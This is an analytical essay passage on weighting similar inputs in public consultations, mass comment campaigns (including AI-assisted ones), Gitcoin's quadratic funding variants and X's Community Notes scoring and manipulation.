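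In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider complained that the pluralists' heavenly chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent". He estimated that about 90 per cent of people could not get into the pressure system of organised interest groups, and he found business heavily over-represented among those who did.

### What follows for weights

Olson and Schattschneider give an aggregator good reason to correct for missing people, but much less reason to discount people for being alike. The two corrections can work in opposite directions. Suppose the authority considering the landlords' fee invites comments. Of the 100,000 tenants, 5,000 sign the same letter, while each of the ten landlords sends a different letter from his own lawyer.

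| How the authority counts | Tenants | Landlords |
|---|---|---|
| One for each sender | 5,000 | 10 |
| Square root of each side's number of senders | 71 | 3 |
| One for each distinct letter | 1 | 10 |
| One for each side | 1 | 1 |
| One for each person affected | 100,000 | 10 |

Counting only distinct letters reverses the result. The landlords share an interest and may well have planned their letters together, but their lawyers wrote ten different texts. The 5,000 tenants could have done the same if each had had a lawyer or the time to write an original letter. This rule removes the tenants' main resource, their number, while the landlords can still pay for advertising and expert reports.

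The last row instead gives weight to the 95,000 tenants who did not write. This assumes that they share the interest of those who did, which is plausible for a fee that costs each of them £10 but would need checking on a less obvious question, perhaps by surveying randomly chosen tenants. Cohen and Rogers suggest a more ambitious remedy, in which the government helps poorly organised people to form associations. They argue that it can do this because the mix of groups in a society depends partly on public policy.

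The square-root row is a compromise. *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation* (2007) connects Rousseau's worry about factions with how federal assemblies balance equal and proportional representation. Under that balance, larger countries get more weight in total but less per inhabitant. This makes some sense for countries whose delegates vote on everyone's behalf, but it is harder to justify for tenants who each signed for themselves.

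Counting distinct letters is reasonable if the authority wants information. If it asks what the fee would cost to administer, it may well learn more from ten different letters than from 5,000 copies of one. It should then read the tenants' letter as carefully as any of the landlords', and should not report the result as ten to one against the tenants.

### A right to speak and a claim to weight

In the NAACP and Berkeley cases, the Supreme Court protected a right to join with other people and speak through an organisation. That right doesn't include a share in every count. If an authority reads the tenants' letter once and gives no weight to the other 4,999 copies, all 5,000 tenants remain free to organise, publish and write again. Elections do guarantee each voter a full vote, but she has it as a citizen, and the union itself has no vote. So members who want full weight in some other count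 need a further argument, such as that each of them has an equal interest at stake or has judged the matter separately.

A low weight can still burden the right to organise, for example if joining the union reduces a user's weight from 1 to one quarter. One way to detect such a penalty is to ask whether a non-member who submitted the same thing for the same reasons would receive the same weight. A rule that ignores repeated arguments passes this test, because a non-member's copy of the letter would also add nothing. A rule that reduces the weight of everyone on a membership list fails, because it also discounts a member who investigated rents on her own. On a factual question, membership may be some evidence of copying, but the aggregator could ask all users, including the 700 who belong to no union, what they relied on.

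A union can't claim extra weight for being an organisation. If its official writes on behalf of 300 members who also answer individually, adding the two together would count each member twice. The aggregator can judge the official's letter by its evidence and arguments, and count the members when they answer for themselves.

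## Mass comment campaigns in public consultations

US federal agencies often receive letters like the tenants', sometimes by the million, and have had to work out what to do with them.

### What the law requires of an agency

People submit comments on a draft regulation to an online file called a docket, and the agency must consider whatever is relevant in them. If someone challenges the final rule in court, the judges check whether the agency responded to every comment that raised a significant issue. A court can therefore strike down a rule because the agency ignored one engineer's well-supported objection, or uphold a rule that most commenters opposed because the agency answered their arguments and had good reasons.

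Because copies of a letter raise no new issues, some agencies use de-duplication software to group identical or nearly identical comments, and staff can then analyse the shared text once. In its 2021 recommendation, ACUS proposed a common tool for this purpose. It also suggested that agencies welcome a single letter with many signatures in place of thousands of separate letters. The recommendation covers three kinds of comment:

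| Kind of comment | What it is | What ACUS recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | One of a large volume from the public, often organised and identical | Group the copies, count them all, and explain how senders can check that theirs arrived |
| Computer-generated | Software wrote the substance | Label it or store it separately, and say so if the final rule relies on it |
| Falsely attributed | It carries the name of someone who didn't submit it | Let that person report it and ask the agency to remove it or take the name off |

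ACUS warned agencies not to treat mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments alike. Mass comments mainly take time to process, whereas the other two kinds can mislead an agency. But a tenant who asks a chatbot to put her own complaint into good English may be sincere. A consultant who types a letter himself and signs it with a stranger's name commits fraud even though no computer generated the text. ACUS also recommended tests such as reCAPTCHA, which check that a human is submitting a comment but don't identify that person.

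### The net neutrality docket

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) encountered all three kinds in 2017, when it proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Balla, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, report that almost 22 million comments arrived before the deadline and another 3 million after it. Only about 6 per cent were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second.

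New York's Attorney General investigated the comments and published her findings in 2021. Richard Pierce, a senior fellow of ACUS, summarised the findings in a statement attached to the ACUS recommendation. She classed 18 million of the 22 million comments as fake, split about evenly between the two sides. One college student had filed 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and internet providers had paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against it. Citing the same investigation, Balla, Bull and colleagues give a lower figure of 9.3 million comments under false identities, more than 7 million of them from a single submitter. The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the fake comments on the student's side.

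An agency could not have found the genuine comments by removing duplicates. If 18 million comments were fake, about 4 million were not, but only about 1.3 million of all the comments were unique. So at least 2.7 million of the comments that the Attorney General did not call fake were copies. Removing duplicates would have excluded most of the people who probably signed a form letter in good faith.

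The fake comments mostly cancelled each other out in any tally of support and opposition, but they still did damage. Randolph May, another senior fellow, had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years. He wrote that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for ones that might contain useful data.

### Who runs the campaigns

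Most other dockets look very different. For *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord collected more than 80 million comments from Regulations.gov, 58 million of them on draft rules from 2005 to 2020. These don't include comments to the FCC, which has its own filing system. For each pair of comments on a rule, he measured how much of one consisted of ten-word runs that also appeared in the other. He treated a run that appeared in at least 100 comments as a sign of a mass campaign. He and his assistants then read samples to identify the organisation behind each campaign and the coalition it belonged to.

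Campaigns targeted 816 of the 42,426 dockets open for comment, or about 2 per cent, but those dockets received 99 per cent of all comments. The ten most active organisations generated 44 per cent of the total. Nine were environmental groups, such as the Sierra Club, and the tenth was a general progressive group that often supported them.

| Campaigns in the hand-coded sample | Led by public-interest coalitions | Led by private-interest coalitions |
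|---|---|---|
| Number of campaigns | 183 | 61 |
| Average comments per campaign | 205,183 | 50,241 |
| Campaigns with no opposing campaign | 99 | 26 |

Judge-Lord concludes that companies rarely use mass comments to fake public support, and mostly do so in response to an opposing campaign. A company that already has good access to an agency gains little by involving the public. His results also qualify Olson's pessimism about large groups, since people with small individual stakes took part in large numbers when an established organisation made it easy.

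The commenters are still far from a cross-section of the public. Of the 100 organisations that generated the most comments, 87 lobbied in public-interest coalitions, and only one of those 87 was on the political right. Commenters mostly supported the Obama administration's draft rules and opposed the Trump administration's, a pattern Judge-Lord attributes to the organisers' politics. His categories also involve judgement, since he counts a union as a public or a private interest according to its allies on each rule. He acknowledges that organisers of deceptive campaigns design them to be hard to recognise.

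In one of the deceptive campaigns he did find, two groups called Energy Citizens and Energy Nation sent slightly different letters to the same agency. The American Petroleum Institute paid for both groups' websites. The letters had mostly the same signatories, and each group submitted many of the signatures twice, so one person could appear four times. An agency could correct this by counting each name once, without discounting anyone for agreeing with others.

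The payday lender Axcess Financial had its shop staff ask customers to comment on a rule that would limit fees and repeated lending. Judge-Lord thinks the customers had heard little about the rule, because many just asked the government not to close the shop and a few complained about the practices the rule would limit. The customers were real people writing in their own words, so removing duplicate names would not have fixed the problem, which was what the lender had told them.

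### Do agencies respond to campaigns?

In 2020, Steven Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Judge-Lord's summary, the agency cited form letters less often than comments from lawyers and other professionals, and the letters were less closely associated with changes to the rules. One would expect this if staff read comments for their content.

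Judge-Lord objects that the groups that organise form letters also submit technical comments, or work with groups that do. If the agency makes a change that both the Sierra Club's lawyers and its 50,000 letter-writers requested, researchers who compare the two kinds of comment could credit the lawyers even if the letters helped to persuade the agency. The sample also contains nearly 50 campaigns per rule, but rarely more than two or three coalitions run campaigns on a rule, so many of the 1,049 campaigns are parts of the same effort. The effective number of cases is therefore much lower, as it is when voters copy each other.

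These objections weaken the evidence that campaigns have little influence, but they don't show that campaigns have a lot. Many organisers may not expect to change the rule. Judge-Lord describes campaigns that mainly helped a group collect supporters' contact details or show its members that it was fighting.

### Should the numbers count?

ACUS left this question open, and its senior fellows disagreed about it in their statements. Pierce argued that the number of comments should never influence a decision, because a rule has to rest on evidence and a comment that only states support or opposition provides none.

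Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argued that public preferences are relevant under some laws and not others. Whether an animal is endangered depends on its habitat and its chances of survival, so the public's affection for it is not directly relevant. But an agency may have to decide how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of wheelchair users, or how to divide public land between recreation and mining. Those decisions involve values, and the people affected can report their own. Her distinction closely resembles the one between judgements and interests, except that the statute, not the commenter, determines which kind of input is relevant.

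Pierce also objects that comment counts are a poor measure of public opinion, because campaigners decide whom to recruit. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking isn't a plebiscite, partly because commenters are unrepresentative, but she would treat a large volume of comments as a warning that the agency should investigate. In the early 2000s, the US Coast Guard decided to create live-fire practice zones on the Great Lakes, which it considered justified and nearly free of risk. It eventually abandoned the plan, and Mendelson thinks it would have discovered the public's resistance sooner if it had seriously sought comments. Such a warning requires only a rough count. If 5,000 letters are enough to start an inquiry, a campaigner gains little by paying for another 45,000.

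Pierce also predicted that both sides would keep escalating as long as people believed that numbers mattered. Mendelson answered that agencies should deal with fraud directly and not deter real people. She pointed out that companies hire lawyers to write their comments, and everyone still attributes the views to the companies. A person who signs a group's letter deserves the same treatment. This is a good reason to accept that the signer holds the view, though the signer's copy adds no new argument.

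Mendelson worried that ignoring individuals would strengthen industry groups, which already have more money and better access. Judge-Lord's data support her in part, since most mass comments come from coalitions that oppose business or at least don't represent it. But counting letters mainly helps causes that already have an organisation with a long mailing list. It does little for workers such as truck drivers, whom Mendelson mentions because most of them have no union.

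Balla, Bull and colleagues are less alarmed than Pierce. They found no evidence of widespread harm to rulemaking and concluded that mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments were not a crisis "at this time". They relied partly on 2020 interviews with officials who were not a representative sample. Their article appeared in April 2022, before chatbots that could write a passable letter were in general use.

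The European Commission avoids part of this dispute by reporting campaign replies separately. In 2014, it consulted the public on investor-state dispute settlement in a planned trade agreement with the United States. Such settlement allows foreign investors to bring claims against governments before arbitration tribunals. The Commission received almost 150,000 replies, about 97 per cent of them through campaign groups' websites, which supplied ready-made answers. Its report of January 2015 gave the number of these replies and distinguished them from those that individuals and organisations had sent on their own. Under its current guidance, officials should identify campaigns and analyse them separately. Readers can then see how many people joined a campaign without mistaking their replies for that many separate arguments. The Commission still has to decide how much the number of participants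 and the arguments should each matter, and it can separate the replies only if it recognises them as a campaign.

### The Southern California case

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two proposed rules. The rules would have imposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The Los Angeles Times used public records to show that more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026). The board normally receives fewer than ten comments on an item.

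The emails made the district's staff suspicious. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written, and several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about one.

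The district rightly called this result inconclusive. Even if the five had been a random sample, three denials would be consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of the letters being false. The sample wasn't random, because people who learn that a stranger has used their name may be more likely to reply, or may mistake the agency's message for another fraud and ignore it. If staff had chosen the 172 at random and all had replied, the district could have estimated the share of false letters to within about eight percentage points.

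No one has established that AI wrote the letters. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times after the paper's first report that AI hadn't written them, although clients were using the company's AI writing tool in other campaigns. He said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region, and he suggested that those who denied writing had forgotten. He declined to explain how the company had found the senders or produced the comments, citing confidentiality agreements. The consultant who ran the campaign, Matt Klink, didn't say who had paid for it. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

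Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. That is plausible, since five board members voted the other way, but the board was under other pressure too. Klink said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

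A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area used a different platform that advertises custom AI-written letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters that carried their names. The group behind that campaign also denied using AI.

### Why text matching now misses the wrong letters

Whatever happened in Southern California, CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters in place of identical ones. Judge-Lord's ten-word measure shows why this would defeat de-duplication software. Suppose that someone rewrites a form letter and changes each word with probability c, independently of the others. The share of the letter's words that still belong to an unbroken run of at least ten is

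(1 − c)^10 × (1 + 9c).

| Words changed | Words still in a matching run of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% |

Two versions that each change a fifth of the words would share only about 5 per cent of their runs, assuming they never use the same replacement. A person who deliberately changed every tenth word would leave no matching runs. A campaigner can also give a chatbot a list of arguments, without an original letter, and ask for 20,000 letters. These may repeat some stock phrases but will have few long runs in common.

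When varying a letter took effort, identical text was a reasonable sign that the signers had added little of their own. Now a charity that openly asks 5,000 supporters to sign one letter produces 5,000 identical comments, while a consultant who puts 5,000 borrowed names on generated letters may produce almost no matches. A rule that counted each distinct text once would give the charity a weight of 1 and the consultant a weight close to 5,000. The charity could escape the discount by using the same software, even if its supporters put no more thought into their comments.

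Agencies could instead compare what letters mean, using software that recognises paraphrases. This would find more of the consultant's letters, but it would also group letters from tenants who had each written independently to say that they couldn't afford a fee. Their letters mean the same thing because their situations are alike. Grouping them is useful if an agency only wants to read each argument once, but if it wants to know how many people object, discounting the grouped letters would repeat the mistake of discounting the fifty nurses.

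Other evidence can help identify a campaign when its wording doesn't. Judge-Lord's software linked the payday lender's handwritten comments through text in the page headers and footers, and the Southern California emails shared a sender's address. A careful campaigner can remove such traces. An agency can also ask each person to confirm a comment before accepting it, which is harder to evade and directly tests whether the named person sent the comment. The air district is considering a secure portal for comments, although any extra step will discourage some genuine commenters.

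### Bills in Congress and California

The main federal proposal still relies on similar text to identify mass comments. Representative Clay Higgins, a Republican, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill defines a mass comment as one of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments in an organised submission. Agencies would have to label such comments, and could post one sample with the number of copies. They would also have to verify, as far as possible, that a human had submitted each electronic comment.

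Higgins told the House Oversight Committee that the problem he first noticed, before AI, was identical comments from false profiles. His bill addresses that problem better than the newer one involving AI, since varied letters might not meet its definition and a human can submit a comment under someone else's name. The bill would not require agencies to discount mass comments either. The draft states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider these comments in rulemaking, and it calls them a vital part of the process.

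The committee amended the bill and approved it on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. Only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it, according to Legis1. As of August 2026, LegiScan listed no further action.

California's legislature has passed Senate Bill 1159, which targets deception. The bill would prohibit anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted a government agency, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Agencies would also not have to treat messages from AI or bots as if they came from humans. Unlike text matching, the bill would not affect the charity's form letter. But if CiviClick's denial is accurate, the prohibition would not have covered the campaign that prompted the bill, even if all 20,000 names were false.

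Both bills also require someone to identify computer-generated comments. Higgins's draft would give agencies one year to adopt policies on such comments, but would give the Government Accountability Office two years to advise them on how to identify them.

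## Working systems that discount similar donors and raters

Neither bill settles how much a copied comment should count. Some online platforms must answer that question because a formula turns their users' input directly into money or published text. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and similar projects, discounts donors who resemble one another. Community Notes on X and Polis, a tool for large online discussions, both use bridging, which rewards support from people who usually disagree.

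### Quadratic funding

In a Gitcoin funding round, people donate to the projects they like, and a pool of sponsors' money, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, adds to what they give. Gitcoin at first divided the pool by quadratic funding, a formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl developed. If n people give a project the amounts c₁ to cₙ, the formula awards it

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

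The subsidy is this award minus the donations themselves. Multiplying out the square shows that it consists of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors. Four people who give 1 unit each form six pairs, so their project gets a subsidy of 12 on top of the 4 units they gave. One person who gives 4 units draws no subsidy at all, because she has nobody to form a pair with. (Gitcoin then scales all the subsidies so that they add up to the pool.)

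The subsidy exactly makes up for the shortfall that Olson expected when self-interested people pay for a shared benefit, as *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains. Each donor raises her gift until her own benefit from another £1 of project funding equals the square root of her gift divided by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. These fractions add up to 1, so at that point another £1 of funding would bring the donors £1 of benefit in total, which means the project has the right amount.

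The result depends on the donors being selfish. Suppose each of four donors gets a benefit worth 5√F from a project with £F of funding. Each does best to give £6.25, and the formula turns their combined £25 into £100, the level that maximises their total benefit minus the project's cost. If each donor also values every other donor's benefit at half her own, each gives about £39 and the project receives £625. The four benefits add up to only £500, so the project costs £125 more than it is worth to them. The project is overfunded because the formula corrects for donors being indifferent to one another, even when they aren't.

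Miller and colleagues prove that any such sympathy pushes funding above the best level. When projects compete for a fixed pool, the excess comes from other projects' funding. In their example, two people benefit from one project and a third benefits equally from another. If enough of the third person's friends donate on her behalf, her project gets nearly the whole pool, although it helps half as many people.

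This reason for a discount differs from the ones that apply to juries. The friends are real and nobody has misled them, but their donations reflect someone else's interests, whereas the argument for weighting interests equally assumed that each input reflects its sender's own. When Miller and colleagues add up welfare, they leave out the satisfaction of seeing a friend helped. Economists often make this choice, but a generous donor might dispute it.

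### Buterin's limit on pairs

Plain quadratic funding also has no upper bound on what two people can draw from it by acting together. If both double their gifts, their joint subsidy doubles too. Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, proposed to multiply each pair's subsidy by

M / (M + T),

where M is a number that the organisers choose and T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over every project that both people supported. The more money two people have put into the same projects, the smaller the fraction. Gitcoin used a version of this limit in some early rounds.

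With M = 1, our four donors of 1 unit have T = 1 for every pair, so each pair keeps half its subsidy and the total falls from 12 to 6. If two donors each gave 1,000 units to one project, the plain formula would add 2,000 units, but the limit would cut this to just under 2. No pair can receive more than 2M, so a group of k people can receive at most k(k − 1)M from the pairs within it.

The limit treats shared giving as evidence of coordination. A participant in the forum where Buterin posted his proposal objected that people who care strongly about climate change may support all the same projects without having met, and the formula would discount them as if they had conspired. Buterin agreed that his rule penalises genuinely strong preferences more than plain quadratic funding does. He thought this was often a good thing, because close-knit groups already have ways to raise money from their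 members, such as social pressure or taxes, and need the subsidy less. He also argued that climate projects might gain, because they attract people from very different backgrounds.

His reply works for a club that collects dues, but not for scattered strangers with a common interest, whom Olson thought least able to fund their own causes. The formula treats both groups the same because it uses only the amounts. Another participant drew the distinction between interests and judgements by asking whether the voters are there as "pain sensors or as decision makers". A million people who report pain from climate change report more pain than one person does, but they may know no more about how to stop it.

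### Discounting by social group

Miller and colleagues replaced pairs of donors with pairs of groups. Their rule, connection-oriented quadratic funding, starts from a list of social groups and a weight for each person in each group, with one person's weights adding up to 1. For any two groups, it works as follows:

1. Ignore everyone who belongs to both groups.
2. In each group, multiply every remaining member's donation by her weight there and add up the results.
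3. Multiply the two sums and take the square root.

The project's subsidy is the sum of these square roots, counting each pair of groups twice, once in each order. If only one of two groups supports the project, that pair adds nothing.

| How the four donors of 1 unit divide | Subsidy before scaling |
|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 12 |
| One pair and two separate donors | 7.7 |
| Two separate pairs | 4 |
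| A group of three and one separate donor | 3.5 |
| One group | 0 |

The rule gives the same subsidy as plain quadratic funding when each donor is her own group, and no subsidy when all four belong to one group, because there is no one outside the group to agree with. Between these extremes, it treats each group as a single donor who gave the group's total. If 300 members of the tenants' union gave £1 each, they would count as one person who gave £300. If an outsider also gave £1, the union members would draw 17 times as much subsidy as a single £1 donor would in their place.

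A firm could use its departments as the groups and a city could use its neighbourhoods, but Gitcoin knows little about its donors. It considered public records of memberships and event attendance, but only about 20 per cent of donors had any. It dropped another grouping method because coordinated donors could too easily appear unrelated. It settled on treating each project as a group. A donor belongs to the group of every project she gives to, with a weight equal to the share of her donations that went to that project.

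This choice changes what the rule measures. Suppose our four donors each give 1 unit to a software library, and consider what else they support in the same round.

| The donors' other gifts | Subsidy for the library |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 unit each to the same second project | 0 |
| Two give 1 unit to one project, two to another | 2 |
| 1 unit each to four different projects | 6 |

Gitcoin's version discounts donors who support the same set of projects, and it gives no subsidy for a donor who supports only one. It doesn't measure whether donors care about one another. Miller and colleagues assume that people who share a project tend to care about each other's gains, but two donors to a software library may equally have read the same documentation and found that the library works.

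They had also tried a stricter version, which guaranteed that if a group's members all raised their donations, their subsidy would grow only with the square root of the increase. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the rule discounted practically every donation twice, and the projects received nearly equal amounts. Employees, organisers and grant recipients complained in casual conversations that they couldn't see how the good projects were getting more than the others. A rule that discounts all agreement heavily enough also removes the information that agreement carries about quality.

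### The evidence from Gitcoin

Gitcoin introduced the new rule in late 2023 and left each round's managers free to choose it, the old formula or a weighted average of the two. In 32 of the next 38 rounds they chose the new rule or the average, and those rounds distributed about $4 million of a total of about $4.5 million. (Miller and colleagues give an adoption rate of 89 per cent, which fits the share of the money. The share of rounds is 84 per cent.)

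The managers' choice shows what the people running the rounds wanted, but not whether the money went to better projects. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight managers, all volunteers and none employed by Gitcoin. Six said that the old formula favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". They complained that donors didn't have time to read every description and so supported the names they recognised, which rewarded marketing. One added that this corrects itself over time, because a heavily marketed project that delivers nothing loses its supporters in later rounds.

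All eight thought the new rule distributed money better. But one of them, who also called it fairer, pointed out its main flaw. He said that when several people see a project deliver round after round and independently decide it deserves support, they "start getting penalized". Theory predicts this problem for any discount on raw agreement, because agreement can reflect competence as easily as copying.

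Half of the managers worried that the rule would reduce participation. One recalled that under the old formula a dollar might bring a project a hundred, which excited donors and gave projects a reason to recruit them. Under the new formula, a donation may bring in nothing more. Two other managers expected participation to rise, since a donor whose money counts only if she supports several projects will look at more of them. Both views were predictions. The disagreement was partly about the purpose of the rounds, because some managers valued the resulting collaborations at least as much as the division of the money.

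The people who designed the rule also evaluated it. Weyl helped invent both the old formula and the new one, and one of the three authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during parts of the project. They took some precautions, such as asking open-ended questions and interviewing only managers they hadn't spoken to before. But eight interviews are enough only to identify kinds of complaints, not to measure how common they are, and none of the interviewees were donors or applicants.

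Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 people in five groups of five, who chose their donations based on what everyone else gave. Over the range of sympathy they tested, the new rule brought welfare at least as close to its maximum as the old formula or plain donations did. This held even when people cared equally about everyone, so that group membership didn't indicate who cared about whom. But each simulation had a single project and an unlimited pool, so none could test for the problem Gitcoin's managers were complaining about, which was popular projects taking money from others. The simulated groups were also given in advance, whereas Gitcoin has to infer them from donations.

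### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes gives its raters no money to divide. They mark each proposed note on an X post as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply took a majority vote, a partisan bloc could promote the notes it liked and bury the rest, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains. X instead fits a model to all the ratings on the site. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its formula for the rating that a person u should give a note n:

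μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency of ratings on the site, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The remaining term describes viewpoint. It multiplies the rater's position fᵤ by the note's position fₙ on a scale that runs from negative to positive, so it is positive when the two are on the same side. The model learns these positions from the ratings, without labels for which raters are conservative or liberal, by choosing the values that best reproduce who rated what as helpful. As a basic rule, X displays a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

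To see why one-sided support doesn't help, suppose that 900 raters have a position of +1 and 100 have a position of −1. Let μ be 0.2, let everyone be equally generous, and ignore the fitting procedure's small penalties on large values.

| Of the 900, rated helpful by | Of the 100, rated helpful by | Share of all 1,000 | iₙ | fₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
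| 0% | 100% | 10% | 0.3 | −0.5 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The notes in the first two rows have the same helpfulness score, although one has nine times as many supporters. In this simplified case, iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ, so the number of people on a side doesn't affect it. The viewpoint term accounts for the gap between the sides.

If the 900 are the only people who rate a note, the model could attribute their approval to the note's helpfulness (iₙ) or its viewpoint (fₙ), depending on the penalties on each. If the penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the one on fₙ, for example, iₙ is at most about 0.13, and the note stays hidden however many of the 900 approve of it.

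This discount is better founded than Gitcoin's because it reduces the weight only of agreement expected from raters who share a viewpoint. When people who usually disagree both call a note helpful, a common viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the note's quality becomes a more likely explanation.

The method can fail to show accurate notes when one side is right. After the mayoral primary in Los Angeles on 2 June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. One such post had 4.6 million views. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes saying the claim was false. None reached the required consensus, which she says was not for lack of ratings. If the raters who recognise the right answer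 are mostly on one side, the model attributes their agreement to their viewpoint.

### The check for coordinated raters

This model may not distinguish raters who share a viewpoint from raters who are following instructions, so X runs additional checks. In May 2025, X expanded a check it calls "post selection similarity", according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). The name suggests that the check compares which posts people choose to rate. X announced that when it finds anomalous correlations among ratings, or between note writers and their raters, it "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status".

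Under the plain wording of X's announcement, a flagged group's ratings don't help a note at all. Social Media Today reported instead that X would now treat them as if they had all come from one user. Counting the ratings once would be fair if the group is one person with fifty accounts. If it is a birdwatching club whose members all correct the same posts, counting their helpful ratings once would discount the members heavily, and not counting those ratings would exclude them. The announcement mentions only ratings that help a note appear, not those that keep one hidden.

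Whether X mistakes independent raters for coordinated ones depends on what it treats as anomalous. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, studied some 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning. They found that raters return to the same accounts far more often than if they picked posts at random, and that the most active raters do so most. Two strangers who dislike the same senator will therefore rate many of the same notes. A check that compared them with raters who pick posts at random would flag their overlap as suspicious. Loose assumptions about chance made ordinary accounts look coordinated in the research on detectors for the same reason.

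X publishes the program's code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. This lets outsiders test the rule in a way that IMDb's users can't, but it also lets people who want to manipulate the system study it.

### How Community Notes can fail

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used the published data to measure how easily coordinated raters could make support for a note look broader than it was. Among notes that already had at least ten ratings and scored below the median, up to 10.7 per cent could be moved above the display threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

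This figure describes the core model alone. Selvam and colleagues left out X's other defences, such as its search for groups that repeatedly rate together and its waiting period for newly successful notes, and didn't consider how other raters would respond once a note appeared. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the team has since added protections to the live system. Their jobs give them a reason to present the system favourably, but also make their admission of a weakness more credible. Because bridging makes extra support from one side useless, an attacker has to imitate disagreement, which the model can infer only from people's past ratings.

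Keeping a good note hidden may be easier than getting a bad one displayed. Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on artificial data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings, having set how helpful each note was themselves. In a small test where everyone rated everything, the system left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40 per cent of them unpublished in every set-up, even though all the raters were honest.

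Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who marked helpful notes down. X has a filter that removes people whose ratings often conflict with the eventual outcome, and it worked while bad raters were rare. Once they made up about 12 per cent of all raters, they shifted the outcome itself, so the filter no longer removed them. If they marked down every helpful note they saw, none was published. These raters acted separately, so a search for coordination would have found nothing. Truong and colleagues also modelled groups that targeted notes from one side, and estimated that bad raters could suppress such notes once they made up somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent of all raters. It is not known how many real raters behave like this.

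A percentage of raters is also an awkward measure, because a few people do most of the rating. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of raters supply about 80 per cent of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more partisan than the rest. When they reran the algorithm, removing a few dozen of these active raters often changed which notes were displayed. Limiting how much any one person contributes would address this directly, and it would not require working out which raters are similar.

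Indicator, a news outlet, identified five accounts that worked together to try to hide corrective notes during the 2024 British general election. They voted down 97 per cent of the notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts, and an unusually high share of those notes stopped being displayed. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts and acknowledged that their objections were sometimes correct.

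The other case was organised publicly. In March 2025, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The note corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs, and was no longer displayed about 24 hours after the appeal. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another.

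Neither report proves that the campaign caused the notes to disappear, since notes also lose their status when ordinary raters arrive late. Both cases predate X's expansion of its check in May 2025, so they don't show whether the expanded version works. They would also test it differently, because five accounts that keep appearing together leave a strong pattern, while thousands of subscribers who each answer an occasional appeal might leave almost none. The subscribers are also real people, some of whom may have thought the note was wrong.

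All these discounts apply to raters, not note writers. In another article, Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes on display in the first three weeks of May 2026. If those eight make similar mistakes, weighting the raters differently won't supply the notes that a more varied set of writers would have written.

### Polis and group-informed consensus

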